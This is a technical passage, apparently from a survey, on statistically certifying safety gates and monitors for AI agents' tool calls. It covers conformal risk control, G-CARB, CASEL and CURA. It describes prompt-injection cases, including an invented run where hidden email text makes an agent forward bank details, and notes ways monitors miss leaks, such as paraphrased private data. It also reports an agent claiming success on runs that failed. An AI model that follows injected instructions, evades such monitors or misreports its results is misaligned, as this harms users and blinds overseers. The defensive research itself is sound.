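The average of Z, E[Z], is the share of proposals executed times selective harm minus α, with the subtraction done first. As long as the gate executes something, selective harm is at most α if and only if E[Z] ≤ 0. With a 5% limit, Z is 0 for a withheld action, −0.05 for a harmless executed action and 0.95 for a harmful one. At λ3, the 1,000 values add up to −6.9. At λ4, they add up to zero because selective harm is exactly 5%.

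This form turns a ratio into an average and also works when Y is a fraction, such as the share of a payment sent to the wrong account. However, general-purpose bounds on averages waste information when Y is 0 or 1. For λ3, the simple exponential formula from the section on learn-then-test gives a p-value of 0.91, while the binomial test gives 0.14 (own calculation).

An operator can also limit selective harm by limiting executed harm and abstention, since S = H/(1 − A). If executed harm is at most 3.5% and abstention is at most 30%, selective harm is at most 5%. The 3.5% limit is stricter than necessary when the gate executes more than 70% of proposals. λ3 executes 73.8%, and its p-value for the 3.5% limit is 0.22 (own calculation).

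### Why a selective limit needs a floor on automation

A gate can meet almost any selective limit by executing a few obviously safe actions, such as reading a calendar, and withholding the rest. If it executes nothing, the ratio is 0/0 and the limit has no meaning. An operator therefore needs a minimum share of proposals that the gate must execute. The 30% abstention limit already sets this minimum at 70% for traffic like that in the log.

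These are the p-values on the running log with a 5% selective harm limit and the 30% abstention limit (own calculations):

| | λ1 | λ2 | λ3 | λ4 | λ5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed actions | 650 | 710 | 738 | 760 | 795 |
| Harmful executed actions | 12 | 22 | 30 | 38 | 52 |
| Selective harm p-value | <0.0001 | 0.009 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Abstention p-value | >0.999 | 0.26 | 0.0044 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
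| Larger p-value | >0.999 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Larger p-value, 4,000 tasks | >0.999 | 0.086 | 0.0095 | 0.52 | >0.999 |

No threshold passes at δ = 10%, even without a correction for testing five of them. The observed rates for λ2 and λ3 meet both limits, but neither threshold does so by a wide enough margin. To pass on harm, λ3 could have had at most 28 harmful actions among its 738 executed actions.

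The last row keeps all the proportions but quadruples the size of the log. λ3 now passes, even with the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.02. λ2 would pass only if the operator tested it without a correction or reached it in a fixed sequence. The extra data doesn't help λ4, because its observed selective harm is still exactly at the limit.

The two opposing sequences from the section on learn-then-test remain valid for selective harm because their proof does not require the rate to be monotone. With 1,000 tasks, λ1 and λ2 pass the harm sequence and λ5, λ4 and λ3 pass the abstention sequence, so no threshold passes both. With 4,000 tasks, λ3 passes both. But the strictest threshold can be a bad place to start a harm sequence. If the agent executes 40 actions at that threshold and none is harmful, the p-value for a 5% limit is still 0.13 (own calculation), and the sequence stops at its first test.

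### The smallest sample that can support a limit

Suppose none of the m executed actions in the log did harm. The p-value is then (1 − α)^m, so the threshold can pass only if

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

At δ = 10%, the smallest numbers of executed actions are (own calculations):

| Selective harm limit | No harm, one threshold tested | No harm, five thresholds with Bonferroni | One harmful action, one threshold tested |
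|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 77 | 77 |
| 1% | 230 | 390 | 388 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 3,911 | 3,889 |

These numbers count only executed actions, so the log has to be larger. Reaching 230 executed actions takes about 330 logged tasks if the gate executes 70% of proposals, and about 23,000 if it executes 1%.

A gate can pass with the minimum number of executed actions, but it is unlikely to. If its true selective harm is 0.5%, half of a 1% limit, about 32% of logs with 230 executed actions will contain no harm (own calculation). The operator needs a larger log for the gate to pass reliably.

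### Selective Conformal Risk Control

Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, study classifiers that accept some inputs, reject the rest, and return a set of possible labels for each accepted input. One threshold determines which inputs are accepted, and another determines the size of the label set. A larger set is more likely to contain the true label.

The difficulty is that selection can break exchangeability. If the operator sets the acceptance threshold from the calibration cases alone, the accepted calibration cases and an accepted new case are no longer interchangeable. The variant called SCRC-T avoids this by including the new case:

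1. Pool the scores of the n calibration cases and the new case. The new case's label is not needed.
2. Choose the strictest acceptance threshold that accepts at least the required share of all n + 1 cases.
3. If the new case is accepted, apply conformal risk control to the accepted calibration cases to set the size of the label set.

The threshold in step 2 depends on all n + 1 cases in the same way, so the accepted cases remain exchangeable. The accepted share and the loss among accepted cases then both meet their limits on average. However, every new case requires a new calculation.

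The published rule for step 3 rounds in the wrong direction. With m accepted calibration cases, it allows a total loss of (m + 1)α rounded up, minus 1, but the proof requires rounding down. With 20 accepted cases and a 5% limit, the published rule allows a total loss of 1, and the average risk can reach 2/21, or 9.5% (own calculation). The difference is negligible with thousands of cases.

The other variant, SCRC-I, sets both thresholds once and reuses them. It assumes independent cases and guarantees the selective limit with probability at least 1 − δ. It computes an upper bound on the executed-harm rate and a lower bound on the accepted share, and requires the upper bound to be at most α times the lower bound. The guarantee does not cover the accepted share. SCRC-I chooses a threshold whose observed share meets the floor, so the true share may be slightly lower.

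SCRC-I's bounds are too wide for the running log. With five thresholds and δ = 10%, the margin on executed harm alone is 5.1 percentage points, which exceeds the 3.6% of all tasks that a 5% limit allows when 71% are accepted. SCRC-I would choose λ2, the strictest threshold that executes at least 70% of the log, but certifying λ2's selective harm would require about 16,000 tasks in the same proportions (own calculations).

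Xu and colleagues tested both variants on CIFAR-10 and on more than 35,000 retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease. They repeated each experiment 100 times and report that the average accepted share and average risk met their targets. Accepted images had much smaller label sets than rejected ones. SCRC-I had an average risk of 9.6% on CIFAR-10 with a 10% limit, a 70% accepted share and δ = 5%.

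That figure is surprisingly close to the limit. With the paper's 10,000 calibration images, the published margins would allow an observed risk of at most about 8% (own calculation). The experiment may have corrected only for uncertainty in the accepted share. Averages over 100 repetitions also cannot show how often individual calibrations exceeded the limit.

When a classifier's risk is too high, it can return more labels, but a plain action gate has no similar adjustment to make once it has decided to execute a payment. The selection step of SCRC-T can guarantee a minimum level of automation for such a gate, but it doesn't provide a way to lower the harm.

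### A joint certificate for harm, automation and utility

*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) gives a procedure that jointly certifies a limit on harm among executed actions and a minimum level of automation. It assumes that cases are independent and that the grid of thresholds is chosen without using the certification data. The procedure also bounds utility, defined as the average value of executed actions minus the penalty for withheld ones.

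For each of the m settings on the grid, the procedure does the following, with n cases and a loss between 0 and 1:

1. Compute Z for every case, and from these values an upper bound on E[Z]: the average of Z, plus √(2v ln(64m/δ)/n), plus 7 ln(64m/δ)/(3(n − 1)), where v is the sample variance of Z.
2. Compute an exact binomial lower bound on the share executed, with an error probability of δ/(16m).
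3. Compute a lower bound on utility.
4. Certify the setting if the bound on E[Z] is at most zero and the bound on the share executed is at least the floor.

It then returns the certified setting with the highest utility bound, or "infeasible" if no setting is certified. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the bounds hold simultaneously across the grid, so choosing the best setting afterwards does not invalidate them.

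The square-root term in step 1 depends on the observed variance of Z. When the gate executes few actions, or harm among them is rare, most values of Z are near zero, so the bound is tighter. As the automation floor π falls, the main part of the joint certificate's margin grows only as 1/√π, while the margin of a bound that ignores the variance grows as 1/π.

On the running log, the certificate returns "infeasible". It would need about 15,000 tasks in the same proportions to certify λ3, compared with about 3,200 for exact binomial tests with Bonferroni (own calculations). It needs more partly because it supports features the exact tests lack, such as fractional losses and the utility bound. But it also divides δ between harm and automation, which is unnecessary at a fixed threshold if the test uses the larger of the two p-values.

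Yu and Liu tested the certificate on image classification and segmentation. For segmentation on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, they set a 10% limit on wrongly labelled pixels, a 10% automation floor and δ = 10%. With 4,000 images, the procedure certified a setting in 29 of 30 random splits, and the typical one accepted 22.1% of images. A simpler bound certified no settings. None of the 29 settings exceeded the risk limit on the test images.

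On ImageNet, a larger image collection, the certificate accepted up to 27.5%, 80.5% or 82.9% of images, depending on the classifier. A simpler bound that used the observed acceptance rate reached the same maximum each time, because a classifier can accept nearly everything if its label sets are wide enough. The joint certificate did better at lower acceptance rates. On ADE20K, a smaller segmentation dataset, the simpler bound did better, but the sample was too small for the joint certificate's theorem to apply. These floors of 1% and 10% are far below the 70% in the running log, so the joint certificate's advantage may be smaller for a highly automated gate.

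The certification data must stay separate from the design of the system. In one of their simulations, information from those data leaked into the design, and 24.8% of 1,000 adversarial trials violated the limits, although δ was 10%. With separate data, there were no violations.

### SCoRE

Bai and Jin's method, SCoRE, decides whether to trust the model on each new case by comparing it with the calibration cases, without using the grid. It assumes only that the cases are exchangeable, and it controls averages.

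For each new case, SCoRE computes a non-negative number e from the calibration data and the case's score. It constructs e so that E[L × e] ≤ 1, where L is the unknown loss from executing the action. To limit average executed harm to α, the gate can execute the action only when e is at least 1/α. Whenever it executes, αe is at least 1, so the harm is at most α × L × e, which averages at most α (own derivation).

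For selective harm, SCoRE considers a batch of new cases together. It limits the average of

(harm from executed actions in the batch) / (number of executed actions, or 1 if there are none).

One way to choose which actions to execute is to find the largest k for which k actions in a batch of b have e ≥ b/(kα), and execute those k. The same reasoning shows that the average is at most α (own derivation).

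With one action per batch, this quantity equals the executed-harm rate, since the denominator is always 1. An agent that needs an immediate decision on each payment therefore gets a guarantee on executed harm, not selective harm. Batches in which the gate executes nothing count as zero. Because there is no automation floor, the gate could execute actions in only one batch out of 20, all of them harmful, and the quantity would still be 5% (own calculation).

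Bai and Jin apply the method to drug discovery, where it limits the average cost of pursuing inactive compounds, and to partly simulated hospital data, where it limits the total error of predictions for 50 patients a day. In both cases, decisions can wait until a batch has been collected.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Data assumption | What it bounds | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
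| SCRC-T | Exchangeable | Selective loss and share executed | On average |
| SCRC-I | Independent | Selective loss | With probability 1 − δ |
| Joint certificate | Independent | Selective loss, share executed and utility | All together with probability 1 − δ |
| SCoRE | Exchangeable | Executed loss, or loss per executed case in a batch | On average |

Yu and Liu compared their bound with simplified versions of SCRC-T and SCoRE on ImageNet settings with low acceptance. Their bound was 8.8 percentage points above the 5% limit, the SCRC-T version was 45 points above it, and the SCoRE version was one point below it. They warn that the simplified versions do not reproduce the published methods, and the three bounds also guarantee different things.

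### An implementation with two thresholds

*Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, an example from the Python risk-control library MAPIE, gives working code for a selective limit and an abstention limit. An LLM judge scores each answer to a question for hallucination, or made-up information. Answers scoring at or below λ1 count as correct, those scoring at or above λ2 count as hallucinated, and the judge abstains on those in between.

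The library takes as input this decision rule, a grid of threshold pairs, the risks with their target levels, and a confidence level. In the example, at least 85% of the answers accepted as correct must be correct, at least 80% of those rejected must be hallucinated, and the abstention rate must be at most 20%, all with 90% confidence. For an action gate, the 85% target would correspond to a selective harm limit of 15%, and scores between the two thresholds would correspond to asking the user.

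The library certified three pairs and chose the one with the least abstention, λ1 = 0.4 and λ2 = 0.5. On the test data, 92.3% of accepted answers were correct, 88.0% of rejected answers were hallucinated, and the judge abstained on 7.7%.

Among the pairs that met the targets on the calibration data, λ1 = λ2 = 0.4 had the least abstention. On the test data it never abstained, 81.6% of the answers it rejected were hallucinated, and it also met every target. The judge's scores are simulated from known distributions, so the true percentage can be calculated, and it is 81.3% (own calculation). The pair was acceptable, but the calibration data could not show this with enough confidence. Requiring the certificate raised abstention by about eight percentage points in this case.

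### Too little data or too weak a score

When a procedure certifies nothing, the limits may be impossible to meet, or the log may be too small to show that a threshold meets them. Yu and Liu prove that their procedure will find a setting if one exists far enough inside both limits. But in their COCO experiment, the proof required risk to be 71 percentage points below a limit of 10%, which is impossible. The proof also requires the share executed to be at least twice the floor, which is impossible when the floor is above 50%. An "infeasible" result is therefore not evidence that no acceptable setting exists.

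To find out which problem they have, an operator can test the opposite claim, that no threshold on the grid meets both limits. For each threshold, they compute one p-value for the claim that it meets the harm limit and another for the claim that it meets the abstention limit, then double the smaller one. If the result is at most δ at every threshold, they can conclude that none is acceptable. This needs no further correction for the number of thresholds, because the conclusion can be wrong only if the test rules out an acceptable threshold (own derivation).

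Three pairs of limits give different answers on the running log (own calculations):

- **5% selective harm and 30% abstention:** λ3 meets both limits on the observed rates. If these are the true rates, its harm test would pass in roughly 40% of fresh logs of 1,000 tasks and 85% of logs of 4,000. More data would probably solve the problem.
- **2% selective harm and 25% abstention:** every threshold clearly breaks at least one limit. The largest of the doubled p-values is about 0.005, so the operator can conclude that none of the five is acceptable. More data of the same kind will not help.
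- **5% selective harm and 25% abstention:** λ4 has exactly 5.0% selective harm and 24.0% abstention. If these are the true rates, λ4 is acceptable but will pass in at most about one log in ten, however large the log is.

An acceptable threshold might lie between λ3 and λ4, so the operator should test a finer grid before replacing the score.

Retrying after a refusal also uses up part of the permitted error. An operator who plans to test after 1,000 tasks and again after 4,000 can allow 5% for each attempt. The Bonferroni cutoff for each of the five thresholds is then 0.01, and λ3 still narrowly passes on the larger log, with a p-value of 0.0095.

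To loosen the limits after seeing the log, the operator needs the separate upper bounds from the section on dependence. Five thresholds and two risks require ten bounds, and dividing δ = 10% equally among them leaves 1% for each. λ3's upper bounds are then 6.1% for selective harm and 29.6% for abstention, so the first 1,000 tasks can support a selective harm limit of 6.1% but not 5% (own calculations).

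### The best trade-off a judge allows

If the data are sufficient and no threshold is acceptable, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, can be used to find how much better any gate could do on a single action with the same information. Assume that the distribution of actions, labels and visible information is fixed, and that blocking does not change what the agent proposes. Let B*(β) be the lowest possible false-block rate among all rules that miss at most a share β of harmful actions. The best rule takes the ratio of how likely the visible information would be for a harmful action to how likely it would be for a harmless one, and blocks when this ratio is above a cutoff. When the ratio equals the cutoff, the rule may need to decide at random.

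Ray points out that no rule, ensemble or wrapper using the same information can do better than B*(β). A threshold on the score reaches this frontier if higher scores always correspond to higher ratios. Otherwise, another rule using the same score does better. Information that separates harmful from harmless actions more clearly can lower the frontier.

The operator's limits can be drawn on the same graph. In the running log, 20% of proposals are harmful, so with miss rate M and false-block rate B, abstention is 0.2(1 − M) + 0.8B. A 5% selective harm limit and a 30% abstention limit then require (own derivation)

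M ≤ 0.21 × (1 − B) and B ≤ 0.125 + M/4.

λ3, with M = 15% and B = 11.5%, lies inside this region on the observed rates. If a judge's frontier never enters the region, no threshold on its score can meet both limits.

Ray tested 23 language-model judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo: 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 goals of prompt-injection attacks. The chance that a judge scored a random malicious instruction above a random benign one ranged from 66.0% to 85.8%. Ray then repeatedly split the instructions in half, used conformal risk control on the malicious instructions in one half to set each judge's threshold, and measured the result on the other half.

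At a 5% limit on misses, every judge had to block everything because there were too few malicious instructions. The limit needs at least 19, and half of 35 is only 17 or 18, so even a perfect judge would have had to block everything. With three more malicious instructions, another outcome would have been possible (own calculations).

At a 10% limit, the rule allows no misses among the 17 or 18 calibration cases, so the lowest-scoring malicious instruction determines the threshold. For Gemma-2-9B, a small open model released in 2024, this produced the 1% miss rate and 78% false-block rate cited in the first section. If those rates applied to the mix of actions in the running log, the gate would withhold about 82% of proposals (own calculation). At a 20% limit, the measured miss rate was 13.8%, but its upper confidence bound was 26.4%, so the experiment could not confirm that the limit held.

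The high false-block rate reflects both the small sample and the judge's limited ability to separate the two groups. The rate was also measured on instructions alone, not full tool calls with their context. The wording of an instruction to send a payment may not show whether it is a legitimate request from the user or a malicious one in an email.

In another experiment, Ray gave judges 123 pairs of tool calls with identical actions and instructions, where the instruction came from the user in one version and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge given only the action could do no better than chance at telling them apart. When the judges were also given the source of the instruction, a 7-billion-parameter model scored the unauthorised call higher in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 56.1%, and a half-billion-parameter model in 50%. These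 pairs test only one clue and do not measure accuracy on real traffic, but they suggest that an operator whose gate fails because its score is poor should check what information the judge receives before collecting more labels.

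## Runs of many actions: choosing the unit that is counted

Each task in the running log is a single action, so counting tasks is the same as counting actions. Most agents take many actions per task, so the operator has to decide whether one calibration case is a step (a single proposed action) or a run (the whole sequence of steps on one task). This choice determines how much evidence a log contains and whether a 5% limit applies to steps or to runs.

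### Why steps from one run are not separate cases

The steps of a run are not exchangeable, because their order matters. An agent that pays an invoice opens the email, looks up the recipient and then sends the money. The reverse order is far less likely, because the agent doesn't know what to pay until it has read the email. The steps also share causes. If the email contains an attacker's account number, the attack affects every later step that uses the number.

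*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) defines a form of exchangeability for grouped data in which the groups are exchangeable with each other, and so are the observations within each group. Agent runs can meet the first condition but not the second, because their steps have an order. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) therefore treats each complete run as one case. The steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable.

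Counting each step as a separate case overstates the evidence when harm is correlated within a run. Suppose a log has 100 runs of 20 steps, and the operator wants at most 5% of steps to be executed and harmful. If the 2,000 steps were independent, the exact binomial test at δ = 10% would pass a threshold with up to 87 harmful executed steps. If harm on any two steps of the same run instead has a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the observed rate is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times larger, and the log provides only as much evidence as about 417 independent steps. A threshold with a true rate of 5% would then pass in roughly 29% of logs, not 10% (approximate own calculations).

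An operator who needs a limit per step can draw one step at random from each run, as Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) do in *CASEL*, a system that decides how closely to check each tool call. The operator can instead use the share of harmful executed steps in each run as a fractional loss. Either way, 100 runs count as 100 cases.

Splitting the data by run is also necessary but not enough. Although Feng and colleagues split theirs this way, their formula still counts every step in the calibration set as a case.

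### How a low step rate can hide frequent harm

Suppose each step has a 1% chance of executed harm. The chance that a run of 20 steps does harm at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^20 = 18.2%.

This formula assumes that every step has the same chance of harm and that the steps are independent. Ray gives a version for a gate that misses a share β of harmful proposals. If each of H steps is harmful with probability q, the chance of an unsafe run is 1 − (1 − qβ)^H. This version holds only if the steps are independent, the gate applies the same rule at each one, and its decisions don't affect later proposals.

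If the steps in a run are not independent, a 1% rate of harmful steps can mean harm in anywhere from 1% to 20% of 20-step runs (own calculation). The figure is 1% if all the harm falls in a few runs where every step is harmful, and 20% if no run has more than one harmful step. Opoku and Banahene prove that, in general, a run's risk is at least its largest step risk and at most the sum of its step risks.

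### Two routes to a 5% limit on unsafe runs

An operator who wants at most 5% of 20-step runs to do harm can divide the limit by the number of steps. Ray proves that this works:

1. A run is unsafe only if the gate executes a harmful proposal on at least one step.
2. The chance of this is at most the sum of the chances at each of the 20 steps.
3. The chance at one step is the probability that the proposal is harmful times the miss rate, so it is at most the miss rate.

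A miss rate of 5%/20 = 0.25% therefore keeps the share of unsafe runs within 5%. The proof holds for any dependence between the steps of a run. Assuming the steps are independent would raise the allowed miss rate only to 0.256% (own calculation).

A 0.25% limit on the average needs at least 399 harmful examples, by the same calculation that gave 19 cases for a 5% limit. These examples must also be exchangeable with the harmful proposals at every step of a deployed run, which is a strong assumption if late harmful proposals look different from early ones. Several examples from one run would be correlated, so the safest choice is to take one per run. If one run in 50 contains a harmful proposal, collecting 399 examples this way takes about 20,000 runs (own calculation).

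The other approach assigns one loss to the whole run, equal to 1 if the gate executes at least one harmful action and 0 otherwise. This loss never falls as λ grows, so Ray applies conformal risk control to it directly, without dividing by the number of steps. A 5% limit then needs at least 19 runs. This assumes that complete runs are exchangeable, including in their length and how often they contain harmful proposals.

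| | Divide the limit by 20 | Use a whole-run loss |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity calibrated | Miss rate, at most 0.25% | Share of runs with executed harm, at most 5% |
| Minimum for the average guarantee | 399 harmful proposals | 19 runs |
| Minimum for 90% confidence at one fixed threshold | 920 harmful proposals | 45 runs |
| What must match deployment | Harmful proposals at every step | Complete runs |
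| Run length | At most 20 steps | As in the calibration runs |

The 90% figures are our own calculations and assume independent cases. All these sizes are minimums, because they allow no executed harm in the log. With 399 harmful examples, λ must be below the lowest score among them. With 19 runs, a gate that allows harm in 10% of runs would show none in about 14% of logs (our calculation). A log of 200 runs is more practical, since it allows up to nine harmful runs under a 5% average limit.

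The first route requires far more data, but its limit still holds if harmful proposals become more common, because the proof allows for every step being harmful. The whole-run limit can fail in that case. If only 2% of logged runs would do harm without a gate, calibration may set a threshold that approves every action, and the gate would then block nothing if attacks increased.

### G-CARB and the gate that stops at the first refusal

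A loss defined over a whole run has to work with a gate that decides before each action. Opoku and Banahene combine the step scores S_1, …, S_T into a single score, 1 − (1 − S_1) × … × (1 − S_T), and accept or reject the run as a whole. This suits an agent whose only output is a final answer, but not one that makes payments, because Opoku and Banahene's loss is 0 for any rejected run, even if a payment went out at step 4.

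*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate that acts during the run. The gate executes each proposal that scores at most λ. At the first proposal that scores above λ, it stops the run and hands control to a person or a sandbox (an isolated test environment).

To measure harm, the researchers keep a ledger of every action the agent executes before the stop. The ledger has five categories of harmful events: leaks of private data, financial actions, irreversible actions, messages to others, and security events. The loss is 1 if any of these events has occurred, and it stays at 1 even if the agent later repairs the damage.

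The ledger can catch harm that no single action reveals. In one example, an agent reads a private certificate, copies a field from it into a note, and emails the note outside the organisation. Each action may look harmless on its own, but the ledger records a leak when the email goes out.

Yu and colleagues prove that two things can prevent a gate from controlling harm per run. One is measuring harm as a share of executed actions instead of runs. Suppose every run executes 20 actions and 30% of runs do harm, always at the last action (own example). The share of harmful actions is then 5% in each harmful run and 1.5% on average across all runs. A gate calibrated to keep this share within 5% could let every run finish, although 30% of them do harm.

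The other obstacle is missing information. Suppose a share p of runs would end in a harmful email without the gate, and the gate receives exactly the same scores in these runs as in the harmless ones. It then allows the email with the same probability q in both, so the share of runs that cause harm is p × q. Keeping this share within a limit α requires q ≤ α/p. With p = 20% and α = 5%, q can be at most 25%, so the gate has to block at least 75% of the harmless emails as well.

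G-CARB addresses the second problem by choosing which earlier records to use when scoring a proposal. It builds a graph that links two records if, for example, they share an identifier or the later one reuses exact text from the earlier one. For an email or payment that private data could reach, it keeps only the records on the path from that data to the proposal. If there is no such path, it keeps the proposal and the earlier records that lead to it.

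The score is a sum of fixed weights, capped at 1, and needs no extra call to a language model. An external send with no other warning signs scores 0.37. An unrelated private record in the history would raise this to 0.63, but G-CARB drops the record, so the score stays at 0.37. If private data reaches the send, the score is 0.99 (own calculations from the published weights).

### Why ungated runs are enough for calibration

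The operator can calibrate this gate on runs recorded without any gate. Until the first refusal, the gate has no effect the agent could notice, so the agent proposes the same actions it would without a gate. After the refusal, the agent executes nothing more on its own. The operator can therefore simulate the gate by cutting off a logged run at the first score above λ.

For example, suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, and hidden text tells the agent to forward the user's bank details. The invented run has five steps:

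| Step | Action | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the email | 0.10 |
| 2 | Look up the recipient | 0.40 |
| 3 | Forward the bank details (harmful) | 0.30 |
| 4 | Pay the invoice | 0.60 |
| 5 | Confirm to the user | 0.10 |

The replay gives a different result for each threshold:

| λ | Steps executed | Executed harm | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | No | No |
| 0.5 | 1 to 3 | Yes | No |
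| 0.7 | 1 to 5 | Yes | Yes |

At λ = 0.3, the gate would accept step 3 if the run reached it, but the gate stops the run at step 2. Raising λ never shortens the executed part, so a run that is harmful at one λ stays harmful at every larger λ. The operator counts the harmful runs at each λ and applies conformal risk control to these counts.

Yu and colleagues prove that the replay matches a live run if both have the same starting state and random choices and the gate receives the same information in each. The match fails if the gate issues warnings, edits the prompt, or withholds an action and lets the agent continue.

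### What G-CARB achieved

Yu and colleagues replayed 984 AgentDojo runs from each of two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. They randomly split the runs into equal calibration and test sets and averaged the results over 200 splits. Without a gate, 13.3% of Qwen2.5's runs and 22.5% of Qwen3's caused harm according to the ledger.

When a gate was calibrated on the step rate, most of this harm did not show up in that rate. With a 5% limit, the step rate for Qwen2.5 was 2.7%, but 13.3% of runs still did harm, the same as without a gate. For Qwen3, the step rate was 3.4% and 15.4% of runs did harm. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of counting steps instead of runs, because this gate also scored each proposal without its history.

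With the same 5% limit, G-CARB kept harm to 3.5% of runs for Qwen2.5 and 4.1% for Qwen3. It stopped about half of Qwen2.5's runs and 99% of Qwen3's, so the Qwen3 result is little evidence of whether the gate can tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

On AgentDojo, G-CARB roughly halved the number of records used for scoring. For Qwen2.5 at the 5% limit, the agent completed about ten percentage points more tasks than when the score used the full history. A random selection of the same number of records did about as well, so the graph itself did not improve the results. Removing any unrelated private records prevents some unnecessary stops because, with these weights, such records raise the score.

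The graph did help in tests the researchers built for the purpose. In one, with 80 leaks and 240 similar but harmless runs, every gated version stopped all the leaks. G-CARB stopped none of the harmless runs, scoring with the full history stopped a third of them, and random selection stopped two thirds. In a related test, the researchers removed both the data identifiers and the exact matching text. G-CARB then missed every leak, so it may also miss leaks in which an agent paraphrases private data. The ledger has a similar weakness, and nobody has independently checked it for errors.

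### Adding failure as a second limit

A run fails if the task is not complete when the run ends, whether the gate stopped it or the agent made a mistake. Suppose the gate ends the run at the first action it refuses. As λ grows, the failure rate never rises, because executing more of a run can only add completed tasks, and harm per run never falls. The thresholds that meet both limits therefore form an interval, as they did for single actions.

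Yu and colleagues report task completion but set no minimum for it. Without a gate, Qwen2.5 completed 43.6% of tasks, so its failure rate was 56.4% and no threshold could have met a 50% limit on failure. At the 5% harm limit, the version with randomly selected records, which performed much like G-CARB, completed only 16.8%. A run can count as both completed and harmful, so some completed runs may have done harm.

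To test both limits, the operator replays every run at each λ and records whether the run did harm and whether it failed. The tests are then the same as for single actions, except that each run counts as one case.

Suppose each task in the running log is a run of up to 20 steps, with the same totals as before. At λ3, 30 of the 1,000 runs cause harm and 379 fail. For limits of 5% and 42%, the p-values are 0.0013 and about 0.005, so λ3 passes even with the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.02. With only 100 runs in the same proportions, three cause harm and 38 fail. The p-values are 0.26 and about 0.24, so λ3 does not pass, even though the log may contain as many as 2,000 steps (own calculations). The two sequences from opposite ends also work here if the operator has a grid of thresholds.

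### CASEL and a budget for predicted harm

A system can also keep a running total of harm during the run and become stricter as the total grows. Zhang and colleagues tested this as an optional part of CASEL, which scores the risk of each proposed tool call by multiplying the estimated probability that the call is wrong by the estimated severity of the consequences. CASEL then executes the call directly, verifies it, tries it in a sandbox, or asks a person for approval. The choice depends on the remaining risk, the resources the check requires, and whether the action is reversible.

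The test was a simulation with 20 repetitions, each with 6,000 runs of 20 actions. The researchers assumed that verification leaves 42% of errors, the sandbox 15% and human approval 4%. A run counts as harmful if at least one wrong action has serious consequences, and as successful if no action is wrong. All the systems below except the ungated agent used the same amount of computation on checks.

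| System | Successful runs | Harmful runs | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 29.5% | 32.8% | 0% |
| Checks the calls most likely to be wrong | 48.8% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Checks the calls with the highest risk score | 46.3% | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 47.0% | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with a harm budget | 45.8% | 11.8% | 4.3% |

CASEL halved the share of harmful runs compared with checking the calls most likely to be wrong. Checking the calls with the highest risk score reduced harm slightly more but needed more human approvals. Even with CASEL, 53% of runs failed, so it would not meet a strict failure limit in this simulation.

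The harm budget made CASEL worse. Each directly executed action adds its risk score to a total, and once the next action would push the total over the budget, CASEL checks that action instead of executing it directly. After the budget runs out, CASEL uses its checks on low-risk actions late in the run, which leaves less computation for dangerous ones.

Actual harm from directly executed actions also exceeded the budget. Zhang and colleagues prove that average harm from these actions stays within the budget if each action's score is at least its true expected harm. The proof does not assume that steps are independent. But the true expected harm was higher than the score on 54% of directly executed steps. Actual harm was 10% over a budget of 0.04 per run, measured in units of consequence, and 2% over a budget of 0.08.

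This understates the problem, because the budget leaves out harm from actions that CASEL checked but did not fix. With that harm included, average harm at the 0.08 budget was 0.167 per run, about twice the budget. CASEL's total adds up predictions, so any errors in them carry over to the budget. G-CARB's ledger avoids this problem because it records the actual harm in labelled runs, and calibration corrects for errors in the score.

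In the simulation, the researchers calibrated CASEL's per-step threshold on one random step from each of 40,000 runs, to limit the average harm of directly executed actions. The true average never exceeded any limit they certified. However, their general-purpose bound needed a margin of about 0.010, and the strictest limit it could certify was 0.014. At that setting, the true average was only 0.0035.

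### CURA and alarms on failing runs

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) applies learn-then-test to whole runs, but it limits false alarms instead of harm. It monitors a desktop-computer agent and tries to detect failure before the run ends. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, but claimed success in 64 of those 71 runs, so its own reports are a poor guide to failure.

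At each step, CURA combines six signals into a number S_t. The signals include the length of the agent's output, phrases such as "going in circles", and how unusual the screen changes are. It then updates a running total,

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + S_t − 0.5),

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold θ. A few odd steps soon fade from the total, while a long stretch of them builds up. Raising θ lets more runs continue, like raising λ.

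To choose θ, Kumar and colleagues use only successful runs and record whether each would have triggered an alarm at any point. Twenty steps from one run therefore count as one case. They start from the highest θ and run exact binomial tests in a fixed sequence, with δ = 5%. The results were:

| False-alarm limit | Successful runs with an alarm | Failed runs detected | Median steps before the end |
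|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

To check the guarantee, the researchers split the successful runs 200 times into separate sets for fitting, calibration and testing. False alarms in the test set exceeded the three limits in 2.0%, 4.5% and 6.5% of the splits, close to the permitted 5%.

At a threshold tuned to a 10% false-alarm rate but not certified, stopping runs when the alarm fired saved 27% of steps but reduced the share of fully solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%, because a stopped run does not complete its task. Passing flagged runs to a stronger model instead raised that share from 80.3% to 84.5%.

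CURA provides no limit on harm, and Kumar and colleagues report no harm rate. The alarm also responds to struggling, and an agent may not struggle during a harmful run. It detected none of the failures on media-player and document tasks, where the agent usually finished quickly and confidently. An agent could pay the wrong account just as quickly and confidently. To limit both risks, an operator would have to label each run for harm and test harm and failure together at every θ.

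## When deployment differs from calibration

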